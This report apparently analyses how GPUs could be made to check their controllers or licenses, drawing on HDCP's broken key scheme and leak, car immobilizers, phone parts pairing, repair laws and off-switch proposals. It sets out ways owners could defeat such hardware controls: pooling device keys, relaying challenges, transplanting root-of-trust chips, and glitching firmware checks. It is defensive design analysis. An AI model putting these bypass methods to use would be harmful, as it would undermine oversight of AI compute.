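Step 5 works much like a lease that lasts two seconds.

The scheme needs little storage, since forty 56-bit keys take up 280 bytes. There are about 138 billion possible selectors. Any player can agree on a key with any display without contacting a server.

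### Why both devices get the same number

*An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems* (Blom, 1985) described the idea behind this method. In a network where every pair of users needs its own key, each user would have to store a key for everyone else. Blom instead gave each user a small amount of secret data from which to calculate all of those keys. The data comes from a secret symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers in which each row is the same as the corresponding column.

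Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006), a blog post from the university's technology policy center, gives an example with four keys per device instead of forty. This matrix produces its numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Alice's selector marks positions 1 and 2, so her secret keys are the sum of rows 1 and 2, which is (26, 19, 12, 7). Bob's selector marks positions 2 and 4, so his keys are the sum of rows 2 and 4, which is (13, 13, 22, 5).

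Alice adds the keys that Bob's selector picks, her second and fourth, and gets 19 + 7 = 26. Bob adds his first and second and gets 13 + 13 = 26.

Alice's total is the sum of the four cells where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 4, which is 7 + 6 + 12 + 1. Bob's is the sum of the cells where rows 2 and 4 cross columns 1 and 2, which is 7 + 12 + 6 + 1. These are the same four numbers because the matrix is symmetric. In general, if S is the matrix and a and b are the two selectors, Alice's keys are Sa and Bob's are Sb, and

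b · (Sa) = a · (Sb)

An eavesdropper who sees only the selectors can't calculate the total without either device's secret keys or the matrix.

### How forty devices reveal the master secret

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed out in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that this calculation is linear. Every secret key is a sum of numbers from the matrix, so someone with enough keys can recover the matrix with ordinary algebra.

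The small example has two more devices. Charlie's selector picks positions 1 and 3, so his keys are (22, 16, 5, 19). Diane's picks positions 2 and 3, so hers are (10, 21, 11, 14). If the four owners pool their keys, they can add Alice's to Diane's and subtract Charlie's, which leaves twice row 2, or (14, 24, 18, 2). Halving this gives row 2, and subtracting row 2 from the keys of Alice, Diane and Bob gives rows 1, 3 and 4. The group can now calculate the keys of a fifth device, Ed's, from its public selector alone. It can also calculate keys for devices it makes up.

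Breaking the real system takes 40 devices, but not every set of 40 works, because some selectors duplicate information from others. Crosby and colleagues found that a random set of 40 was sufficient about 30% of the time, while a set of 50 almost always was. Because the selectors are public, an attacker can check whether a set will work before extracting any keys. The final calculation takes a few seconds.

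Attackers could get the keys by opening devices, reverse engineering video software, or buying them. The license agreement offered 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so forty sets cost $64 at that rate.

Blom had described this limit in his own scheme, which let the designer choose how many users would have to cooperate to break it. A group of that size can work out every user's key, while any smaller group learns nothing about the keys of users outside it. That might be acceptable in a network with a few trusted members, but it was poorly suited to a consumer product, whose buyers could easily collect forty devices.

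HDCP's designers chose the method to save space on the chip. They wanted the whole system to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, and Crosby and colleagues estimated that a system using standard cryptography would need up to 30,000. A GPU maker wouldn't face this constraint, because a GPU has billions of transistors and already contains standard cryptography for its own attestation.

Signing each selector would have stopped attackers from inventing new devices, but the flaw would still have let them clone existing ones and decrypt their video. The film industry went ahead with HDCP anyway. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) observed that five years of publicity about the flaw didn't seem to have changed the industry's plans.

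### The leak of the master key

In September 2010, someone posted the master key online. Intel confirmed it was real, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the company could use it to generate working device keys. It is unclear how the poster obtained it. Researchers later extracted keys from 41 monitors, without visibly damaging them, and calculated the master key from them, showing that the 2001 attack was practical.

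If someone extracted the keys from one television, Digital Content Protection LLC could revoke them by adding the television's selector to a signed list that came with new films. Players would then stop sending it video. But as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains, the leak let anyone generate keys as the company did. A device on the list could switch to another of the 138 billion selectors. Crosby and colleagues had also described a device that sends the player's own selector back to it. To block that device, the company would have had to revoke the player.

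Intel argued that HDCP would remain effective because making a chip that used the key would be complex and expensive. Fourteen months later, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany used the key to break HDCP with a board containing a programmable chip. The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011) put the cost at $200, while Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* put it at $350.

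Intel also argued that hundreds of licensees would keep using HDCP and that it could sue anyone who sold devices to defeat it. Princeton CITP likewise expected the big manufacturers to keep their licenses, and described HDCP as less a security system than a tool for shaping the electronics market. A GPU rule might similarly keep reputable server makers compliant after its cryptography had failed, but it would do little to stop an owner who was already smuggling chips.

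### What version 2 changed

Version 2, first published in 2008, replaced the matrix with standard public-key cryptography. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) describes version 2.2, in which each receiver (usually a display) has its own private key and a certificate with the company's signature. The player does the following:

1. It verifies the certificate and looks for the receiver on the revocation list.
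2. It encrypts a random master key with the receiver's public key and sends it.
3. It waits up to a second for a value that the receiver can calculate only after decrypting the master key.
4. It sends a new challenge, which the receiver must answer within 7 milliseconds. This is the locality check.
5. It sends the key for the video.

The company's signing key isn't stored in any player or display, so an attacker who extracts the keys from forty receivers can imitate those receivers until the company revokes them, but can't create a new one that players would accept.

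HDCP devices still all share one secret, a 128-bit constant. Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture* shows that version 2.3 receivers need it. Devices use the constant to encrypt and decrypt video, so a leak would weaken the system but would not let anyone forge a certificate.

The locality check is meant to stop people from relaying protected video over the internet. It is far looser than distance bounding, since light in a fiber could travel 700 km and back within the 7-millisecond limit. The player may also try the check up to 1,024 times, so a relay with variable delays passes if just one reply arrives in time.

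*A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1*, a 2012 blog post, described two flaws in the previous version. One concerned a shortcut that lets devices reuse a master key. Some receivers had no secure place to store the key, so they encrypted it and gave it to the player to keep. They encrypted the key by combining it with a pad, a string of secret bits that varied only with the player's nonce. Combining the encrypted key with the same pad restores the original. Players don't have to authenticate themselves, so an impostor could reuse an old nonce and get the receiver to decrypt the key. Martin Kaiser confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy phone.

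The other flaw was in the locality check. Slow receivers could use a version of the check in which they calculated the answer before the timer started. The devices didn't authenticate the messages they used to agree on a version, so an attacker between them could make the player use this version and the receiver use the normal one. The attacker would then have unlimited time to fetch the answer from a receiver in another country.

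Version 2.2 fixed the shortcut by making the pad depend on random numbers from both devices. It also changed the calculation in the slow form of the locality check, so that an answer from one form no longer worked in the other. Timing still caused problems. Synopsys' *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3* mentions corrections from July 2021 that affected the locality check again.

SPDM also begins with a negotiation, but its later signatures cover a record of the exchange, which would expose this kind of tampering. The GPU should still allow as few options as possible. If it accepts a weaker mode to support older controllers, an owner who wants to cheat will choose that mode.

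### Converters with genuine parts

Nobody has publicly broken the encryption in HDCP 2.2, but people have found ways to get unprotected video out of it. In December 2015, Digital Content Protection LLC and the film studio Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the Chinese maker of HDFury boxes, which sit between a player and a display. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists 14 HDFury products. The plaintiffs tested three and reported that each decrypted protected video and passed it on unencrypted. LegendSky advertised one of them, the Integral, as a way to show HDCP 2.2 content on displays that didn't support that version.

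LegendSky replied that the Integral only downgraded the protection to an older version, which it said the law allowed, according to TechRaptor. Even if that was true, a downgrade to version 1 would leave the video with protection that anyone could remove using the leaked key. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* reports that LegendSky also countersued for defamation and monopolization. The two sides settled confidentially. HDfury then made the self-interested claim, in *From the most persecuted to the first ever fully compliant device*, that the Integral was the only device of its kind that followed HDCP's rules and that competitors' splitters and switchers did not.

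Such boxes most likely pass version 2's checks because they contain licensed parts, an explanation a commenter on OSNews also gives. A licensed receiver chip has a genuine certificate and is designed to decrypt video. The player can't detect whether the chip's output goes to a screen or to an unprotected socket. HDCP requires a repeater, a device that passes video on, to report everything connected to it, but a converter can avoid this by presenting itself as a display.

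The equivalent of these boxes would be a controller card with an approved root-of-trust chip but no working sensors, which someone could build and sell to GPU owners. The risk would grow with the number of companies allowed to build controllers, and HDCP had more than 550 licensees.

One advantage of an authority for GPUs is that it would have far fewer devices to track than HDCP's. If each controller served eight GPUs, the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count would need about 2.5 million controllers. The registry of pairings described earlier could cover that many, but a similar one for televisions would be unworkable.

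### What carries over to GPUs

The table compares both versions of HDCP with the GPU protocol described earlier, assuming each controller has its own DICE keys and is paired with eight GPUs.

| | HDCP version 1 | HDCP version 2 | GPU that checks its controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of each device's keys | One master secret | A separate key pair for each receiver | A separate secret in each controller |
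| What forty stolen sets of keys allow | Creating any number of valid devices | Imitating forty receivers | Imitating forty controllers, enough for 320 GPUs |
| What would break the whole system | The master secret, which attackers can calculate from devices | The company's signing key | The signing key of the authority, a controller maker or the GPU's maker |
| How revocations arrive | With new films | With new films | With new policies from the authority |

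HDCP gives owners a reason to accept revocations by delivering the updated lists with new films. A GPU can keep computing without anything new from outside, so its leases would have to depend on the current policy.

Old devices were a lasting problem for HDCP. Version 2.2 equipment had to work with versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the specification also provides for converters between versions 2 and 1. Film companies can now mark content so that players won't send it to devices that use the older versions, but customers with older televisions then can't watch it in full quality. GPU owners would also object to replacing their controllers, but there are fewer of them than television owners, and they already replace servers every few years. An authority could therefore more realistically set a date after which GPUs would reject an old type of controller.

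HDCP also shows that honest users notice these checks mainly when they fail. Princeton CITP judged that HDCP's main practical effect was to add one more way for a television not to work properly. In a data center, a similar failure would leave a cluster idle.

### Copying a film and freeing a GPU

HDCP differs from a check on GPUs in one important respect, because it protects films, which are easy to copy. One person with a converter can record a film and share it with everyone, so HDCP has to work on almost every device to keep the film from spreading. Computing power can't be copied, so an owner who gets around the check on one GPU gains the use of only that GPU and has to do further work for the next one.

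This helps, but the work has to be expensive to deter a rich owner. Suppose that freeing the eight GPUs in a server took a $200 board, like the one the Ruhr researchers were reported to have used, and four hours of a technician's time. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need $2.5 million in boards and 50,000 hours of labor, or 25 technicians for a year. If each GPU cost $30,000, the boards would add less than 0.1% to the $3 billion price of the GPUs. To add 10%, the bypass would have to cost $24,000 per server. The project might still attract attention, since it would involve many people and thousands of unusual parts.

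The advantage disappears if an attacker exploits a software flaw or obtains a signing key. An owner who found a flaw in the GPU's check could use the same exploit on every GPU of that model and share it with others, just as people share a film. If the authority's key leaked, anyone could sign a policy that approved fake controllers, and if the GPU maker's firmware key leaked, anyone could sign firmware without the check.

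After such a break, the authority could refuse leases to unpatched GPUs, but that wouldn't stop a GPU whose lease check no longer worked. So a class-wide break could permanently remove the controls on chips already held by an uncooperative owner. The GPU should therefore contain only public keys for checking policies and firmware, so nobody could recover a signing key by taking GPUs apart. The signing keys would need much stronger protection than any single controller.

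## What do car immobilizers and parts pairing show?

Car immobilizers greatly reduced car theft, even though thieves eventually learned to defeat many of them. They are a useful precedent because the car itself checks the key, just as a GPU would check its controller. But an immobilizer protects a car's owner from a thief in a hurry, whereas a GPU's owner may be the person trying to defeat the check. Parts pairing, which ties a phone's components to its main board, is closer to the GPU case. It has also led to repair laws that a rule for GPUs might have to work around.

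### How an immobilizer works

An immobilizer stops a car's engine from running without the right key. It cuts off the ignition, the fuel, the starter or some combination of them (Potter and Thomas, *Engine Immobilisers*). Most new cars already control these systems through an engine computer, so the key check can be built into that computer.

The key contains a transponder, a small chip that answers radio signals. With early designs, security experts feared that a thief could record the key's code with a hidden receiver. Down To Earth's *Not so easy* (1996) describes a Siemens design that avoids this:

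1. The engine computer sends a random number to the key.
2. The key combines the number with a secret code and returns the result.
3. The engine computer checks the result and starts the engine only if it is right.

As with an SPDM challenge, replaying an old answer doesn't work, but here the car and the key share a secret. In the GPU protocol described earlier, the GPU corresponds to the engine computer and the controller to the key.

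*Vehicle immobilization revisited* reports that a car key usually authenticates to a separate computer, the body control module, which then authenticates to the engine computer. In this design, the engine computer never checks the key directly, so a thief can attack either link. A GPU would have the same weakness if it relied on the baseboard's controller to check the BMC.

### The effect on car theft

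The European Union required immobilizers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The rule gave researchers a natural experiment because it depended on a car's date of manufacture, not its risk of theft.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch theft records from 1995 to 2008 to compare 24 car models that manufacturers had sold both with and without an immobilizer. The comparison adjusted for the model, the car's age, the year it was made and the year of the theft. An immobilizer reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Thefts of older cars without one rose by about 26%, probably because some thieves switched to easier targets, but the 26% estimate is imprecise. Subtracting it from the 72% gives a net fall of 46%.

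The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered the net figure to 40%. It put the cost of preventing one theft at 1,700 euros, based on fitting 34 cars with the device at 50 euros each.

The American evidence suggests a larger effect. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) examines a system that General Motors began installing in its most frequently stolen models in 1986. The car's computer read a coded capsule in the key and shut down the ignition if the code was wrong. Among models that received the system, yearly thefts of new cars fell from 9.5 per 1,000 in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. Among similar American models without it, the rate barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.3.

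Farrell credits immobilizers with the entire 80% fall in the US vehicle theft rate between 1990 and 2020. He also argues that the Dutch estimate is too low, partly because many of the cars most attractive to thieves already had immobilizers when that study began. Other researchers he cites credit immobilizers with only about half of the falls in Britain and Australia. The General Motors comparison is strong evidence that immobilizers protected particular models, but weaker evidence that they explain 30 years of national decline, since many other crimes also fell in that period.

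GPUs could have a similar displacement problem. If new GPUs checked their controllers, people who wanted to avoid controls would look for older GPUs that didn't, and millions of those already exist. But displacement should fade sooner than it did with cars. Immobilizers took about 20 years from their first appearance to reach almost 90% of Dutch cars, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect a generation of GPUs to stay useful for frontier development for at most about four years after its successor launches.

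### Cars sold without immobilizers

Hyundai and Kia were slow to install immobilizers in the cars they sold in the United States. HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study by an institute that analyzes American insurance claims, found that immobilizers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other manufacturers.

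Before 2020, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were close to the national average. They then climbed, partly because videos on social media showed people how to steal the cars. Claims for the most vulnerable cars rose above 37 a year per 1,000 insured, while the average for all makes stayed below three.

The cars had the same weakness before 2020, but few thieves knew how to exploit it. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating a lack of known evasion as evidence that a GPU check is secure.

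In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia introduced a software update that prevents an eligible car from starting without a key in the ignition if the driver locked the doors with the key fob. HLDI found 46% fewer theft claims for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before finding that they wouldn't start. Thefts of cars without the update also fell, so thieves may have been losing interest in both brands. According to Carrier Management (2026), the two brands' share of American vehicle thefts dropped from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025.

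By December 2024, almost two years after the launch, only 41% of the eligible Hyundais had the update, even though their owners had a good reason to want it. GPU owners would have a good reason to avoid an update that restricted their chips, so a regulator couldn't rely on them to install it voluntarily. Retrofits were more successful in Australia, where Farrell credits a national program to fit immobilizers to older cars with reducing thefts of those cars, but the owners there also benefited.

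### How the checks weakened

Some immobilizers had poor cryptography. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues, 2020) studied a proprietary cipher with 80-bit keys. In Kia and Hyundai immobilizers, only three bytes of the key were unpredictable, so a computer could quickly try all of the about 17 million possibilities. Toyota calculated its keys from three constants and information that anyone could read from the transponder, such as its serial number. A GPU could avoid these mistakes by using standard algorithms and a random secret for each device.

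A harder problem is that owners lose keys, so a car needs some way to accept new ones. Garages enroll a new key with a diagnostic tool that connects to the car's electronics, and a thief with a similar tool can do the same. The car can check that the enrollment command is valid, but not whether a mechanic or a thief sent it.

A thief might also replace the engine computer with one that already accepts a different key. This works because the immobilizer protects the engine computer and not the engine, which will run with any compatible computer. A check on the GPU's die would resist replacement much better, because an owner couldn't replace the checking circuits without also replacing the circuits that do the AI computation.

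Keyless cars are also vulnerable to relay attacks, in which thieves pass the signal between a car and a key fob inside the owner's house. The owner of a GPU could similarly relay its challenges to a controller elsewhere. Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* reports that American thieves are increasingly using relays and exploiting flaws in diagnostic ports.

### Why theft still fell

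The same article reports that vehicle thefts in the United States fell by 23% in 2025. *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the insurers' crime bureau NICB, shows that the decline continued. Theft can evidently fall even when checks are imperfect, for several reasons.

Van Ours and Vollaard report that thieves needed about ten years to learn how to bypass an EU-standard car immobilizer by reprogramming the car's electronics. Until then, they had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. Even afterward, reprogramming took preparation and technical knowledge, so most casual thieves could not do it.

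Casual thieves used to commit a large share of car thefts. Farrell summarizes a review of studies from four countries, which found that immobilizers mostly had a larger effect on temporary thefts, such as joyriding, than on thefts in which the owner never got the car back. In Britain, temporary theft almost disappeared, while theft for resale or parts continued.

Manufacturers also kept improving the devices. General Motors replaced its original system with a second version, then with a supposedly tamper-proof one, and, after thieves defeated that too, with transponders. British industry standards went through six generations between 1993 and 2014. Each year's new cars were therefore harder to steal, and the older, less secure ones were gradually scrapped.

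Only part of this applies to GPUs. A ten-year delay would be valuable because it would outlast the useful life of most GPUs. Better checks in each generation would also help. But there are few casual GPU evaders to deter. A company that wants to run thousands of GPUs outside the rules is more like a professional car thief, the kind immobilizers deterred least. The 40% and 80% figures are therefore poor forecasts of how well a GPU check would work.

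### How parts pairing works

With parts pairing, a manufacturer gives a screen, battery or camera its own identifier, and the device's software checks that identifier against a record of the parts that belong in the device. After an unapproved swap, the device may disable a feature, run more slowly or display a warning. Someone with the right software can update the record to include the new part, so whoever controls that software decides who can complete a repair.

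The iPhone is the best-known example of parts pairing. It displays a warning if it can't confirm that a new screen or battery is genuine. When the iPhone 13 came out in 2021, replacing its screen also disabled Face ID, the phone's face recognition, unless the repairer moved a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one. Skilled repairers soon did this under a microscope. Apple later removed the restriction with a software update.

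The chip transplant shows a weakness that GPU checks could share. The phone identified the chip, but the chip was no longer evidence of which screen the phone had. In a server, someone might similarly move an approved root-of-trust chip to a card with no working sensors.

In 2024 Apple began to let some iPhones accept and calibrate used Apple parts. It also extended its anti-theft lock to parts, so a phone restricts calibration of any part that came from a phone its owner has locked. This allows ordinary repairs but makes stolen parts less valuable. It also requires a record of which parts are still tied to another phone, much like the registry of GPUs and controllers discussed earlier.

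### What repair laws allow

Oregon restricted parts pairing in 2024. For products first made and sold after January 1, 2025, Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) bars a manufacturer from using pairing to do any of the following:

- Stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part, even one that the manufacturer hasn't approved
- Reduce a device's functions or performance
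- Display misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner can't immediately dismiss

Manufacturers must also give owners and independent repairers the same tools that authorized repairers get, including software that pairs new parts. The state can seek penalties of up to $1,000 a day.

The law's definitions exclude nearly all data center equipment, although the law does not mention data centers. It applies only to products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes, and it exempts products that have never been on retail sale to consumers. It therefore excludes eight-GPU servers but probably covers gaming graphics cards.

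Other laws could have a wider scope. Techdirt's *'Right To Repair' State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) reports that eight states had passed repair laws of some kind by August 2026. *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), from the repair-shop trade group Tech Care Association, lists new laws in Texas, Connecticut and Kansas. Oregon's 2025 expansion covered electric wheelchairs, according to the *Oregon Right to Repair Summary*, and did not extend the law to servers.

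Enforcement of these laws has barely begun. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported Colorado's first case in September. But repair disputes already involve expensive commercial machinery. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission settled with the tractor maker John Deere over its repair restrictions, according to Techdirt's *right to repair* coverage. So a GPU regulator shouldn't assume that repair rules will always be limited to household goods.

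If a state applied Oregon's wording to servers, a GPU that only reported an unapproved controller would probably be legal, because the law lets manufacturers identify parts. A GPU that slowed down or stopped in response would probably be illegal if the replacement controller otherwise worked.

Oregon's security exception wouldn't do much to protect a regulator's check on a GPU's owner. Manufacturers don't have to provide tools that override anti-theft or privacy measures without the owner's authorization, but the exception covers only measures that the owner has set. The owner wouldn't have set the regulator's check and would willingly authorize someone to override it. A GPU rule would therefore need its own exemption, or a federal law that overrode state law on this point.

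The exemption could be narrow, covering only the step in which a GPU accepts a new controller. Manufacturers could still be allowed, or even required, to provide manuals, spare parts and diagnostic tools for everything else. Independent repairers could still fix a fan, a power supply or a GPU's memory without asking anyone for permission.

### Who may approve a replacement controller

Any pairing scheme must settle who can authorize a replacement, and cars and phones illustrate the drawbacks of two simple answers. If anyone with a common tool can enroll a new car key, thieves will get the tool. Reserving the pairing of new phone parts for the manufacturer lets it charge what it likes for repairs or refuse to do them. Enforcement on GPUs is meant to constrain the owner, so letting the owner authorize replacements would defeat it, as would giving the owner the keys to the BMC's firmware.

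A better arrangement would separate the physical repair from the approval. Any technician could install the new controller. The GPUs and the controller would then produce a signed request containing their identities, which the owner would send to the authority. The authority would check that the new controller wasn't already paired with other GPUs and that the old one was no longer in use, then sign the new pairing. It could handle most requests automatically.

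The workload looks manageable. If 2% of the roughly 2.5 million controllers estimated earlier failed each year, the authority would receive about 50,000 requests a year, or 140 a day. It could also look for unusual patterns, such as an operator's replacements jumping from the usual 250 a year to 1,000, which would justify a visit.

Approval would have to be quick, and cheap or free. If a repaired server sat idle for a week awaiting approval, honest operators would press for a way around the check, and dishonest operators could use it too. A short grace period after a repair would reduce the pressure but allow some uncontrolled computing.

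### When the owner is the adversary

An immobilizer protects the car's owner, who keeps the key safe, reports a theft and usually has no reason to help the thief. The thief often works in a public place and has to finish before someone notices. Phone repairers have much more time, but many only want the repair to work. A GPU's owner might have both the time and a strong reason to defeat the check.

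| | Car immobilizer | Phone parts pairing | GPU that checks its controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the checking | The engine computer | The phone | The GPU |
| What it checks | The key | Parts such as the screen | The BMC, NIC or DPU |
| Who can approve a replacement | Anyone with an enrollment tool | The manufacturer, or repairers with its software | The authority, in the design above |
| Who might try to defeat it | A thief | The owner, a repairer or a seller of stolen parts | The owner |
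| Time available | Often minutes | Hours or days | Months, or longer |

A GPU's owner also has easier access than a car thief, because the genuine controller is already in the server. When immobilizers made hot-wiring useless, many thieves turned to stealing keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms. A GPU's owner can skip that step and go straight to relaying the controller's answers, disconnecting its sensors or trying to extract its cryptographic key.

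Failed attempts are also much less risky for a GPU owner than for a car thief. A car thief who sets off an alarm may be arrested. The owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster could ruin ten of its 12,500 servers in experiments and lose less than 0.1% of the hardware. Once a method worked, technicians could repeat it in a locked building, and nobody would report a theft. The GPU's own check can't make these experiments risky, but inspections could.

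The immobilizer evidence applies more directly to GPUs that are stolen from an honest owner or disappear between the factory and a lawful buyer, because the owner wants the check to work, as a car's owner does. If a thief took eight GPU modules but left their controller behind, the modules wouldn't run at full speed, and the authority could refuse to approve a new pairing once the owner reported the theft. The evidence is less relevant to a buyer who orders complete servers through a front company, because that buyer receives the GPUs and their approved controllers together.

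## If the GPU must do the checking, what is left for the off-die part?

The off-die part could still observe the GPU and report on it, even if it no longer decided whether the GPU may run. In the peer check described earlier, the GPU blocks its own computation until an approved controller passes the check. A GPU that can do this could instead check a signed license from the authority, without a controller. But a license doesn't show what the GPU is computing, so an authority that cares about this would still want evidence from a controller.

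### The redundancy argument

The argument against keeping the controller has three premises:

1. To stop a GPU that its owner can move, a binding needs a gate inside the GPU, meaning a mechanism that blocks computation until some check succeeds.
2. A GPU with a gate could check a signed license by itself.
3. A license would do everything that the controller does.

If all three are true, the controller adds cost and new ways to cheat, and nothing else.

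There is good reason to think a gate is needed, since an owner can move a GPU away from its BMC or substitute another power supply. Only weaker forms of binding, such as a missed-report rule, can work without one.

The GPU could check a license itself. Most of what a peer check would add to the GPU, such as the authority's public key and a protected timer or counter, would also work for a license check. A license check wouldn't need code for querying another device over SPDM or a current list of approved controller firmware.

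The weak premise is that a license would replace everything the controller does. How much it leaves out depends on how licensing works.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it has a valid license, which its owner can deliver without connecting the chip to the internet. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update could add. Each license is a small signed file containing the chip's identifier, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

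1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a license.
2. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key in its firmware. It also checks that the license has the right chip identifier and a higher number than any license it has already used.
3. If the license is valid, the chip records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance. Otherwise it refuses to compute and requests a license.
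4. The chip subtracts cycles from the allowance as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another license.

Secure boot stops the owner from swapping in a different public key. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses measured in operations or memory transfers instead. They also describe chips that slow down when a license expires.

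A stolen chip would soon stop working under this scheme. The authority could also stop many chips at once by issuing no more licenses. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for pausing large training runs worldwide.

The chip has to prevent its owner from using the same license twice, so it must record license numbers in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Fuses would work, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of fuse memory. If each license used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and week-long licenses would run out in less than two years. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because in this design the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it is turned off.

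Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a license that includes that number. The chip would then reject old licenses without keeping a record of them. An owner also couldn't easily stockpile licenses to use after the authority stopped issuing them. But every restart would require a new license from the authority.

All of this depends on one check in the firmware, which an owner might defeat physically, such as by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Petrie accepts this weakness but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also recommends periodic authorization, presents firmware measures as an imperfect way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

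### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of separate gates, or security blocks, on the die to make physical attacks much harder. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data.

When the chip turns on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its circuit off. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, and the owner sends all the numbers to the authority, which returns a license for each one. The block verifies its license with a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation and turns its circuit off again when the allowance reaches zero.

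An attacker who defeated a few blocks would gain very little, since the others would still keep essential circuits off. According to Petrie, the attacker would have to disable most blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A voltage disturbance that sometimes skips one check would have to succeed against thousands, which the designers could schedule at random times.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for verifying signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

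The blocks' messages could be a bigger problem. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which fits a design with several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, or 16 gigabytes at each renewal for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The network could carry that easily, but the operator of an isolated data center would have trouble distinguishing random numbers from stolen data disguised as them.

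Many blocks also don't help if they share a flaw, or if someone steals the authority's signing key. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs that use different algorithms, including some that compare the license with a stored secret instead of using cryptography. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the authority could use different keys for different batches of chips, or each license could require signatures from several parties.

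### Licenses compared with a peer check

| | Licensing by firmware | Embedded off-switches | Peer check by firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the GPU checks | A license from the authority | A license for every block | The controller's identity and firmware, and its lease |
| What an evader could attack | The check in the GPU, its usage meter or the signing keys | Most of the blocks, or the signing keys | The check in the GPU, its timer, the signing keys, or the controller and its sensors |
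| Lead time | About a year | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for new chips to displace old ones | Probably longer than firmware licensing |
| What the GPU maker must do | Write and sign new firmware | Change the chip's design | Write and sign more complex firmware, and support other companies' controllers |
| Could it work on existing GPUs? | Possibly | No | Possibly, if their management wiring allows it |
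| What it shows about the GPU's work | At most, how much it did | At most, how much it did | Whatever the controller can observe |

The one-year figure is Petrie's best case from 2024. It includes roughly six months to develop a robust version, which Petrie says is hard to estimate without knowing more about the chips. The longer range is Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a peer check, but a peer check needs nearly everything that licensing needs, and more.

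A license is safer than a peer check against several of the attacks described earlier. Relaying a license is harmless because the license works on only one GPU, whatever route it takes. If the GPU doesn't rely on a controller, an owner also gains nothing by using one controller for thousands of GPUs or stealing a controller's key.

All three designs need the GPU maker's help. This undermines one of the main attractions of off-die enforcement, which was that other companies could build it. A peer check would need both the GPU maker and those other companies to cooperate.

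### What a license leaves out

A license limits how much a GPU works but not what it works on. An owner with licenses for 100,000 GPUs could claim to be running a chatbot but do a forbidden training run instead, and the count of clock cycles would look the same. A controller with a fast power sensor might distinguish the two, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with 97% accuracy on undisguised workloads. A controller in the network card could also see which GPUs were exchanging data.

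If everyone trusts the GPU maker, there is a strong argument that the controller is redundant and the GPU should do the monitoring as well. The small processors already on the die have better access to the workload than any outside part, and an owner would find it harder to falsify signals that never leave the chip.

If they don't, a separate controller has the advantage that outsiders can audit its design. To check that the hardware matches, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen controllers and comparing them with the published design. They also suggest fitting three controllers from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote.

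However, auditing the controller would not make the GPU's gate trustworthy. A country might suspect that NVIDIA had left a secret way to open the gate for American companies or close it for everyone else. An open-source controller would give that country better evidence of what the GPUs were doing, but it would not rule out such a backdoor.

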